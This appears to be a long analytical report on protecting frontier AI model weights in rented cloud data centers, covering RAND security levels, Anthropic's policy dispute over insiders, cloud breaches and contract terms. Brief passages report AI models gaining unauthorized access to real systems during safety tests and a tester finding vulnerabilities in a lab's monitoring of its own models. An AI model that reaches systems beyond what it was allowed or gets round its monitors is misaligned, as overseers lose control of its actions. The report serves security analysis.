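An ordinary cloud customer can get past SL2 by buying dedicated machines in a region reserved for sensitive work. The customer then has a dedicated cluster and is limited to the highest security level such a cluster can reach.

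The provider-run cluster is the hardest to rate. RAND's SL4 measures include a policy that third parties never access the weights or the protected setup. Taken literally, this excludes all of the provider's technicians, so no provider-run cluster could qualify. A more lenient reading would treat those technicians as insiders if they passed the same vetting as the lab's own staff. The SL4 rating in the table depends on this reading.

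Anthropic is the only customer at Colossus 1, so it easily meets the requirement for a separate room, but SpaceXAI still runs the building. It is safer to assume the site could reach no higher than SL3, unless the companies have privately agreed to limit outgoing data and vet the technicians.

A lab that leases a building and runs its own machines can set the output limits, choose the racks and decide who opens a server. If the building is a bare shell, the lab can also build its own enclosure and hire its own guards, which may leave the landlord little to do inside. But Anthropic's newer sites, where it leases the chips and another company runs the building, are closer to a provider-run cluster if that company's technicians repair the machines.

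An experienced provider might still do better than the table suggests. A cloud company that already handles secret government data has vetted staff and experience building secure rooms, which a lab buying its first building lacks. The SL5 draft does not forbid a provider from operating the site. If chips could reliably lock out the host and resist tampering, the lab would also have to trust the operator with less. A provider could then plausibly run an SL5 site, but it would have to design the site for SL5 and accept the lab's rules on staff and suppliers. This service would be very different from the dedicated clusters that labs rent today.

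### The 2028 target and its open questions

The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the project's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives three to six months. Labs would prepare the slow parts early and impose the restrictions later. A lab could use a shielded hall as an ordinary data center for years, then cut its connections and tighten access when its models became important enough.

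Six months is realistic only for the final steps, such as installing output limits and changing access rules. A lab could not redesign a chip in that time, and it would struggle to build a data center or vet hundreds of technicians. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so labs may need SL5 just as the first SL5 sites become possible. The Institute for Security and Technology considers it likely that, on the default path, AI will reach the thresholds for automating AI research before anyone achieves SL5. MATS's *Guy*, a short profile of a Task Force engineer, reports that the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs.

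Thiergart and colleagues also list questions that could change the standard. They don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough to keep out the best foreign intelligence services. An employer can check court records and interview references, but it has no access to intelligence that might reveal that an applicant works for a foreign government. Possible remedies are classified government contracts, information sharing or new legal authority. Under the draft, the lab's own security chief or site manager certifies a red zone, and the Task Force also asks whether that provides much assurance compared with government accreditation.

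Traffic between facilities on the protected network has to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different makers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. The Task Force isn't sure this would protect a long-distance line against the most capable states. If it wouldn't, labs might have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives.

The ban on direct connections between weight enclaves already makes it hard to train one model at several sites. During training, groups of chips calculate adjustments to the weights and must regularly combine them. If the adjustments for a two-terabyte model also took up two terabytes, sending them out once under a limit of 5 percent a year would take 20 years. A courier could carry them on an encrypted drive in a day, but ordinary training combines adjustments far more often than once a day.

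Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could run reinforcement learning separately and combine their results once a day by courier. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which each site can run on its own. Nobody has shown that this would work for a frontier model under these rules. If it does not, a lab that wants SL5 will need a single facility large enough for the whole training run, and could not use rented capacity at many smaller sites instead.

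## What protection do the labs claim, and does it cover the cloud provider?

Labs publish safety policies that tie the required security to what a model can do. Each company uses its own terms, and labs rarely rate themselves on RAND's scale. Anthropic has been unusually specific about which thieves it plans to stop, which led to a public argument over whether its promise covers the cloud companies that hold its weights.

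### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered differently from RAND's levels. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduces the third level, which the company put into effect in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 includes measures against both misuse by the model's users and theft of its weights.

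In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on May 14, 2025, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and listed the attackers it had in mind.

| Attacker | In scope? |
| --- | --- |
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorist organizations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
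| Insiders with no access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No |
| State programs that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to exploit unknown software flaws | No |

Anthropic's promise excludes insiders it calls "sophisticated", a word that refers to their access rather than their skill. The promise would cover an attempt to steal Claude by an Anthropic accountant, who would be a "basic" insider, but not an attempt by an engineer who could request an hour on a server running Claude.

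Anthropic adopted this exclusion only days before it activated ASL-3. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote, but the change excluded single employees with access, a group that RAND's SL3 includes.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It was mainly worried about chemical and biological weapons, and it thought that danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

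This reasoning is weakest if the thief publishes the files, because one leak can give many people the model, as happened with Meta's model in 2023. It also relies on few people having access, which is easier to believe of Anthropic's own engineers than of everyone who works on a provider's servers.

Version 2.2 addressed partners in a single clause, which required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment" with different safeguards. The promise therefore covered weights on AWS and Google Cloud, but the duty was Anthropic's, and the clause required nothing specific of the partner.

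Anthropic also had to develop plans for audits. It expected these to include outside validation of its risk assessment and attack tests by recognized experts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the company had met the standard. If the company could not show that it had done so, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling.

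### The dispute over cloud companies' staff

In November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude through Microsoft, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, accused the company of probably breaking its security commitments. He argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) that a lab's weights are no more secure than its compute providers.

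Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and Habryka saw no reason to exempt such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers could use Claude in many of these companies' cloud regions, so he inferred that its weights were in many ordinary data centers. If a senior executive ordered a theft, the company's team could alter the access logs, or redirect a new Claude server to a machine it chose, and then take as long as it needed with the hardware. He thought a competent team could extract the weights from such a machine without too much difficulty. He cited Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, which recommends protections that most data centers lack.

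Habryka did not think Anthropic had been especially reckless, and he called its security commitments unrealistically aggressive. But he complained that the company was not doing what it had promised.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for the cloud companies. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed this concern.

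Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also said the scenario was out of scope. He read "insider" broadly, citing the definition published by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

Habryka replied that a definition this broad would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas the readers he had consulted expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. But Anthropic's footnote defined sophisticated insiders by their access to *systems that process* weights, and many more people have that access. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves and was not sure why the text was worded as it was.

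The discussion therefore produced three possible meanings of "sophisticated insider", and they cover different people.

| Meaning | Provider's repair technician | Provider's executive who orders a theft | Provider's team that runs Claude for customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own employees with access (Habryka) | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| Anyone with access to systems that process weights (the footnote's wording, applied to partners) | Excluded | Excluded, if the executive has or can request access | Excluded |
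| Anyone with authorized access to the weights (Karnofsky) | In scope | In scope, unless authorized | Excluded, if authorized |

Version 2.2 favors Habryka's definition. Anthropic attached the footnote on insiders to the words "internal employees" and justified excluding insiders on the grounds that few "employees" could steal a model. It dealt with partners in a separate clause. Karnofsky's best support is the broader usage in the security field. RAND's 2024 report doesn't settle the question, because it gives company employees as an example of insiders but rarely mentions anyone else.

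Karnofsky's definition also narrows Anthropic's obligation less than it seems to. A technician who can open a server but has no authorization to handle the weights is in scope, so Anthropic has to be able to stop that person. Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to the same machines without authorization would find theft quite difficult, but said he was not confident.

Even if Habryka is right about the definition, Anthropic broke its promise only if a provider's team could have extracted the weights. Habryka inferred that they could from general knowledge of hardware, without demonstrating it. AWS's barriers against its own operators weaken his case for remote theft, but the 2025 attacks on Intel and AMD processors strengthen his case for theft by someone with physical access to the machine.

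He was probably wrong about Microsoft at the time, because Anthropic was running the Microsoft Foundry service for Claude on its own infrastructure. He had taken Claude's arrival on Foundry to mean that its weights were going to many Microsoft data centers, whose security he considered substantially worse than Google's or Amazon's.

Anthropic could also point out that it promised protection against "most" attackers. This is a weak defense, since it named corporate espionage teams explicitly.

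The dispute matters more if such a theft is likely. Habryka guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. Amazon and Google would risk a great deal by trying, because each owns a stake in Anthropic and is due more than $100 billion from it.

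A bribed technician seems a more likely thief than a cloud company acting on its executives' orders. If a criminal group paid the bribe, the theft would be in scope under Habryka's definition and Karnofsky's. If a foreign intelligence service recruited the technician to steal Claude's weights, the theft would be out of scope under all three, because Anthropic excluded states that specifically target it, including through "insider compromise".

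### What Anthropic kept in version 3

Karnofsky told Habryka that he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy. Anthropic instead rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the disputed passage. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has no list of attackers, no definition of an insider and no clause on partners' environments. Its closest provision requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

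Anthropic still commits to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment Anthropic will keep regardless of what its competitors do.

Anthropic turned its promise of stronger security into a recommendation. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required at least the ASL-4 security standard, meant to protect weights from state-level attackers. Under version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that all developers of such models adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but says it cannot commit to this alone. It promises to pursue ambitious research projects on security and to delay development in some circumstances, for example when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic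 risk is contained.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people. It also noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

In its new recommendations, Anthropic writes that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Since Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, a lab could meet the recommended standard without protecting its weights from them if they all joined such a regime. No such regime exists yet, so the recommendation gives a lab no reason to leave its providers out of its threat model.

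### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic now publishes details that were once in the policy in its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an appendix on the security of model weights. According to a security blog's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ASL-3 is still meant to protect against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not against sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use novel chains of unknown flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that higher standard.

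This admission is more useful than the promise, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. RAND's SL4 roughly means being able to stop such state attackers, so Anthropic is in effect saying that nobody has fully reached SL4.

Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity, which gives attackers more places to try. And as Anthropic makes Claude's abilities harder to copy through ordinary use, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

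The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, lists of approved software and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Others restrict where weights can be stored, divide the network or reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations.

Most of these controls would stop someone who approaches the weights through Anthropic's own accounts and network. They would do little against a provider's technician who attaches a device to a server, because the technician doesn't need an Anthropic account. Limits on outgoing data might also slow a thief at the provider, if the provider's staff could not change them. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but it redacted the caveats and did not say which six controls they apply to.

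In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for ASL-3 that included sweeps for hidden surveillance devices and intruders, but it did not specify whether the sweeps would cover the data halls it rented. Its plans to buy hardware from vetted makers applied to employees' own devices, not servers. Anthropic called all these descriptions non-binding.

Two security failures in 2026 happened in other companies' systems, though neither exposed any weights. In April, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, according to rud.is. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during safety tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment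 and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a mistake in a third party's test environment.

Anthropic has since announced stronger measures for its most sensitive models. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run them, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. It also postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the protection of its weights. Mathur's account of the announcement does not specify whether Anthropic or a provider operates the buildings that house these clusters.

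### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates models by whether they reach a "High" or "Critical" level in certain dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version required security controls for models rated High, such as restricted access, supplier checks and independent audits. OpenAI did not give a RAND level for these controls, so it is hard to tell which attackers they were meant to stop.

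OpenAI had no security standard for Critical models at that point. It committed to halting further development of any such model until it had specified the safeguards and security controls the model would need. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to be rated Critical, which OpenAI based on its cyber capability. OpenAI said it would limit access to the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

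Limiting who can use a model's dangerous abilities protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from a thief who copies the weights. OpenAI's policy applies to OpenAI itself, and its partners have separate contracts, so the protection of weights at a cloud provider again depends mainly on contracts like the one with CoreWeave.

Google DeepMind, unlike the other two labs, shares a parent company with its cloud provider. Its Frontier Safety Framework is the clearest of the three about RAND's scale. The September 2025 version recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations apply once a model reaches the given capability, and they do not show which security level Google has reached.

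When Google DeepMind trains a model in a Google data center, the host administrators and the lab's researchers work for the same parent company. A rule about insiders can cover all of them, and Google can change how it runs the data center without renegotiating a cloud contract. Habryka's question about whether a provider's employees count as insiders therefore mostly doesn't arise, except for outside contractors and any space Google leases from others.

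Google still has to protect the weights from its own staff. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents related to chip design. Common ownership makes it clearer who is responsible for stopping such a person, but theft is still possible.

### What level have the labs reached?

Thiergart gave the best-known outside estimate in that talk, at the end of May 2025. She thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, and that perhaps the most advanced had begun some SL4 work. Some labs were at a much lower level. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops.

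She presented this as her own estimate and said nobody had stated it publicly. Her task force had about 40 members from across the industry, so she had better information than most outsiders. But she did not name labs, describe a method or distinguish a lab's own offices from the data centers it rented. She was also arguing for more investment in security, which gave her a reason to emphasize the shortfall.

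She gave this estimate a year and a half ago, just as Anthropic was activating ASL-3. It is still consistent with Anthropic's August 2026 statement that no developer meets the bar for state attackers. Security has probably improved since her estimate, but attackers also have better AI tools, and the labs now rent from more companies. A lab's own controls could reach SL3 while one of its providers remained at SL2, and a thief would then target that provider.

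### Which claims has anyone checked?

No independent organization appears to have published a test of how well a lab's weights are protected inside a partner's data center. Clinton, a senior official who knows the details, has said that ASL-3 applies in every cloud environment, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report on models that act against their developers' wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the text of Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but made no redactions. The section includes a brief passage on weight security, but reviewers working from a document cannot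 tell whether a provider's locks and cameras work.

Hands-on testing can reveal weaknesses that a document leaves out. According to rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks earlier in 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring its own models and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. The test did not cover the theft of weights by people.

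Anthropic's current policy does not guarantee an outside test of weight security either. It requires a full external review only when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's oversight trust can request a review in other cases. The company also commissions a compliance review about once a year, but that review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the security works.

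*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also started working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. They could compare Anthropic's claims with its internal records and perhaps read the security terms in its cloud contracts. They would still need a cloud provider's permission to inspect its data halls or staff records.

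## Are weights safer with one provider, with several, or in the lab's own buildings?

Even an embedded evaluator can inspect a rented data hall only if the provider agrees, so a lab has to judge its providers largely by their records. The hyperscalers' long records include both strong defenses and serious failures. Spreading a model over several providers gives thieves more places to attack, but it also lets a lab turn down bad terms and move its work after a breach.

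### The case for large providers

Hyperscalers have dealt with state hackers for longer than most frontier labs have existed. In 2009, the Operation Aurora hacking campaign hit more than two dozen companies, including Google. Google then rebuilt its identity system, the part of a cloud that verifies users and controls what they can access. Wherever possible, Google now records login credentials in a database as it issues them, so it can recognize forgeries.

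AWS and Oracle dealt with the same threat in other ways. AWS signs each request so that the signature authorizes only that action, and Oracle requires every customer to have its own pair of keys. These descriptions come from interviews for the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and private experts that investigated major hacks.

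Large providers can also afford automation and custom hardware. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company automatically patches about 3 million software container vulnerabilities a month. Microsoft has also built an AI system that examines a cloud service's code, identity settings and network together, because attackers often combine several small weaknesses. Microsoft designed its own hardware for guarding cryptographic keys, and AWS designed the Nitro cards that prevent its operators from accessing customers' memory.

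A lab would struggle to match this alone. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, including its researchers and sales staff.

### How hackers got past Microsoft in 2023

In May 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They got into the accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

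When someone signs in to a service like this, the identity system issues a token, a small signed file that proves who the person is. The hackers had stolen a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open government and business mailboxes too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand after a large outage, and it had not finished an automatic system to replace them.

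The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert it had written itself, using a log that Microsoft sold only with a premium license. By the time the Board reported in 2024, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key and still didn't know how or when it happened. Microsoft had published a probable cause in September 2023, soon found that it had no evidence for that explanation, and left the statement uncorrected for six months.

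The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other large providers already had controls that Microsoft lacked, so the case is stronger evidence against Microsoft's decisions than against large providers in general.

The State Department emails that the hackers stole came to about 6 gigabytes if they averaged 100 kilobytes each. A two-terabyte model is more than 300 times larger, so a limit on outgoing data could stop a similar theft of weights even if the attacker had a valid token. But a lab whose employees sign in through the provider's identity system depends on the provider's signing keys. If an attacker forged a token for an engineer who could read the weights, the storage service would treat the attacker as that engineer.

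The case also shows why a lab needs its own access to logs. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic could watch the cameras in its providers' buildings or had direct access to tamper-proof logs. If he is right, Anthropic depends on its providers to notice and report physical intrusions.

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed a separate intrusion by hackers whom the US government had linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. They read corporate email and later reached some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems. This intrusion is more relevant to OpenAI's weights, because Microsoft has its own license to OpenAI's models and runs them for its customers. The Board did not investigate it, and nothing in the Board's brief account suggests that the hackers reached a model.

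### Microsoft's changes and the flaws that remained

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and has since fixed the most obvious weakness. By April 2025, it kept its signing keys in hardware security modules, which use a key without releasing it, and had moved the service that signs consumer tokens to confidential virtual machines. SecurityWeek reported that the keys now rotate automatically. By November 2025, Microsoft had moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign tokens for Entra ID, its identity service for businesses, to confidential computing.

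These changes would make a repeat of the 2023 intrusion much harder, but the wider program is unfinished. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the program's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. The program had 28 objectives in April 2025, so if the number is unchanged, ten are further behind. Microsoft also reports that it blocks 83 percent of its software-building pipelines from using unapproved sources of outside code. An attacker who planted malicious code in one of those sources might still get it into Microsoft's software through the other 17 percent.

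Microsoft calculated these figures itself. The Board had recommended that CISA check the large providers' identity controls every year and publish the results, which would be stronger evidence.

Outside researchers have since found flaws with a similarly wide reach. *One Token to rule them all* describes one in Entra ID that Dirk-jan Mollema reported in 2025. An attacker could have become an administrator of almost any customer's account, created new identities and given them access to the customer's Azure resources. ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and that nobody appears to have exploited it. Practical 365 points out that it had gone undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative.

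In July 2026, the cloud security company Wiz described in *CosmosEscape* a chain of flaws in Azure Cosmos DB, one of Microsoft's main database services. Attackers could have used the flaws to obtain a single secret that unlocked every customer's database. The databases at risk included Microsoft's own for Entra ID, Teams and its Copilot AI assistant, according to SC Media's *Critical Azure Cosmos DB flaw risked cross-tenant compromise*. Two years earlier, the Board had advised providers to limit the scope of their keys, in some cases to a single customer.

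A lab would be more likely to keep weights in file storage than in a Cosmos database, so the danger to weights would come from an attacker using Microsoft's internal data to reach another service. Wiz considered this possible but did not report doing it. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and customers do not need to do anything. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) presents as the main lesson that a provider needs a long time to remove such a secret from a running service, and that customers can do little in the meantime.

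Google has had similar trouble. In 2026, the security company Tenable disclosed a flaw in Vertex AI Workbench, a Google service where data scientists write and run code. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* describes how an attacker could steal another customer's login credentials with little action from the victim. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights would limit the damage if the victim were a lab engineer.

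A good provider also cannot protect a customer that loses control of its account. The European Commission confirmed in March 2026 that some data had left its AWS environment. Webhosting.today (2026) attributes the breach to a failure on the customer's side. A lab that moved from a weak provider to a strong one would still have to protect its administrators' credentials.

### Do neoclouds meet the same standard?

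Neoclouds have much shorter track records. The Board spoke to the major American cloud companies about how they defend their identity systems, and Oracle is the only one of the labs' newer providers whose design it describes. Oracle supplied that description, which covers how customers sign in, so it is not evidence about the guards or technicians at the sites Oracle is building for OpenAI.

A neocloud's lack of published security failures isn't strong evidence that it is secure. Researchers look for flaws in the largest clouds because so many customers use them, and a company with a few dozen customers gets less attention. Certificates such as SOC 2 don't show whether a neocloud could withstand a state attacker, so a lab that wants to know would do better to commission its own break-in tests of the software and the building.

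Neoclouds have some advantages. A company that mainly rents out whole servers has to defend fewer services like the consumer login system whose stolen key hackers used in 2023, or Cosmos DB, which serves huge numbers of customers from shared infrastructure. It may also have more reason to accept a lab's demands, since one lab can account for a large share of its income. CoreWeave lets OpenAI test CoreWeave's systems, and a provider that has not yet built a site can design it to meet a lab's requirements.

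Connecting a new provider to the lab's network also creates a risk that the Board described in the context of acquisitions. In 2021, Microsoft let an employee of a newly acquired company connect a laptop to its corporate network without noticing that hackers had compromised the laptop. The Board warned that smaller companies may have weaker security and that attackers may use them to reach the larger one. A lab would need similar care when connecting its network to a young neocloud's.

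NDTV Profit, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also explored smaller data centers of 20 to 30 megawatts, including in the Nordic countries. Sites of this size suit inference, which needs fewer connected chips than training, but they are expensive to guard to a high standard. It would take 16 to 23 of them to match the roughly 460 megawatts of Nscale's planned site for Anthropic in West Virginia. If each needed two top-level staff present at all times, as the SL5 draft requires, the labs and their providers would need at least 144 to 207 people for this duty alone. A single large site would need only nine if one pair could cover it.

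### What happens when six companies hold the weights

When Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider, a thief looking for OpenAI's weights in a rented data center had one company to attack. Now OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several. Suppose a lab keeps its weights with six providers, and each has an independent 2 percent chance per year of having a copy stolen. The chance that all six get through the year without a theft is 0.98 to the sixth power, or about 88.6 percent. That leaves an 11.4 percent chance of at least one theft, compared with 2 percent for a single provider.

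Over five years the chance would be about 45 percent with six providers and about 10 percent with one. The 2 percent is only an assumption, and other assumptions would change the result considerably.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
| --- | --- |
| One provider at 2% | 2.0% |
| Six independent providers at 2% each | 11.4% |
| Six at 3% each, because the lab's security staff have more sites to check | 16.7% |
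| Four strong providers at 1% and two weak ones at 5% | 13.3% |
| Six at 2%, where half of that risk is a stolen lab credential that works everywhere | 6.8% |
| Six at 2%, but the best model is kept at only two | 4.0% (for the best model) |

In the fourth case, most of the risk comes from the two weak providers. If the lab dropped them, the total risk would fall from 13.3 to 3.9 percent, so the quality of the worst provider can matter more than the number of providers. This is especially true when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, which would look for the easiest way in.

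Flaws that providers share can raise or lower the figure. Aviatrix, which sells cloud security products, describes a technique disclosed in July 2026 that could redirect customers' data, including audit logs, on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. A flaw like this raises the risk at all three companies, but it also makes thefts more likely to happen together. If each provider's total risk stayed at 2 percent and all six always failed in the same year, the chance of at least one theft would be only 2 percent. Most of the harm comes from the first theft, because the lab cannot get the weights back.

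Keeping the best model at a few sites is the simplest way to reduce the risk. Anthropic appears to do this with its new restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. But a lab that wants to sell its best model to millions of people has to run it in many places. Such a lab could still keep an unreleased model at two sites and spread its released models more widely.

### What a lab gains from having several providers

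A lab with several providers can ask for better security before it signs and give the business to whichever company agrees. For example, Anthropic was still negotiating up to $150 billion of future TPU capacity in October 2026. It has less power to change contracts it has already signed, which require minimum payments.

Having several providers also makes a lab more resilient. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller lab because it spreads its computing over several companies. The analyst also distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits.

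Spare capacity could also help after a security failure. In 2023, Microsoft took more than two weeks after the State Department's warning to finish its fixes, and it never established how the hackers had got the key. A lab in a similar position could delete its best model's weights from the affected cloud and run the model elsewhere while it waited for answers. This works only if the lab already has enough suitable chips at another provider, and it cannot undo a theft.

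### When the provider is also an investor or a rival

Anthropic's S-1 describes its largest cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Sales through those three companies made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

Business Standard reports that Anthropic warns these relationships could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". The providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much capacity they give it and how hard they try to sell its products. They could also favor their own models. These are mainly risks to supply, and a provider could cause such harm without seeing the weights.

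The risk to secrecy is that a provider, or someone who works for it, copies the weights. Anthropic does not single out the cloud companies in its warnings about theft, according to press accounts of the S-1. It may still distrust its providers with the weights, since its security promises once covered corporate espionage teams.

Amazon has good reasons to protect the weights. It has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and has an economic stake of roughly 9 percent. At the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking in September, that stake would be worth about $180 billion, and a theft of the weights could reduce its value. AWS also has many other customers who might leave if Amazon stole from one of them. According to thezvi, Amazon and Google receive shares without voting rights, so they cannot use their stakes to outvote the founders on ordinary matters.

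SpaceXAI's incentives are different. It hosts Anthropic at Colossus 1 while developing its own Grok models, and it has a much smaller cloud business to lose if customers stop trusting it. It still has a strong reason to behave well, because Anthropic's payments will come to about $37 billion a year at the full rate. The two risks need separate judgments here:

- **Supply:** SpaceXAI can end the contracts on 90 days' notice once the initial periods are over in 2027, and could then use the chips for its own models. Anthropic can prepare by keeping other capacity ready.
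- **Secrecy:** SpaceXAI runs the building, so its technicians may be able to reach the machines. Extra capacity elsewhere does not prevent theft. Anthropic would need technical barriers and staff controls at the site, or it could keep its most valuable weights away from it.

A lab can reduce its supply risk by adding providers, but each provider that holds a copy of the weights increases the risk that they leak. It can manage both risks by renting widely for ordinary work and being much more selective about where it keeps its best model.

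In its own building, the lab would not have a rival as its landlord and would avoid most of the provider's staff, but it would lose the benefit of the hyperscalers' experience. The risk of theft would fall only if the lab guarded the building well and kept its most sensitive weights out of rented sites. If it left copies of the same model with all six providers, its own building would only add a seventh place where they could be stolen.

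## Can a lab raise its security level after the contract is signed?

Labs sign computing contracts years before they know how dangerous their models will become. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon runs until 2036, and a model that a state would spend $1 billion to steal could exist well before then. The changes a lab can make at that point depend on the terms of its contracts and on how long alternatives take to build.

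### What each kind of contract fixes

A spending commitment fixes an amount of money and leaves most other things open. Anthropic's announced agreement with Amazon covers up to five gigawatts of capacity and the second to fourth generations of Trainium chips, with an option to buy later ones. Amazon says it also includes more inference capacity in Asia and Europe. Anthropic could therefore meet its minimum spending at a hardened site, but it would first have to persuade Amazon to build one. It would also want written confirmation that extra security charges counted toward the minimum.

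A capacity agreement ties the lab to particular machines in a particular place. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Anthropic's deal with Nscale covers 460 megawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at the Monarch campus in West Virginia, starting at the end of 2027. A better site elsewhere would not help Anthropic unless Nscale agreed to substitute it. Anthropic could ask for changes to its own halls, but it would share the campus with Microsoft, which has taken 1.35 gigawatts there, almost three times as much.

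A lab can change its security requirements most easily before the machines arrive, but doing so can weaken its position under the contract. A customer that asks for new walls during construction usually has to give the builder more time. Anthropic's right to terminate the Nscale contract depends partly on missed delivery dates, so asking for better security could delay the date on which it could terminate.

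The SpaceXAI contracts are the easiest to leave. From 2027, either side can end them on 90 days' notice. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay about $9.3 billion over the notice period and would still have the chips during that time.

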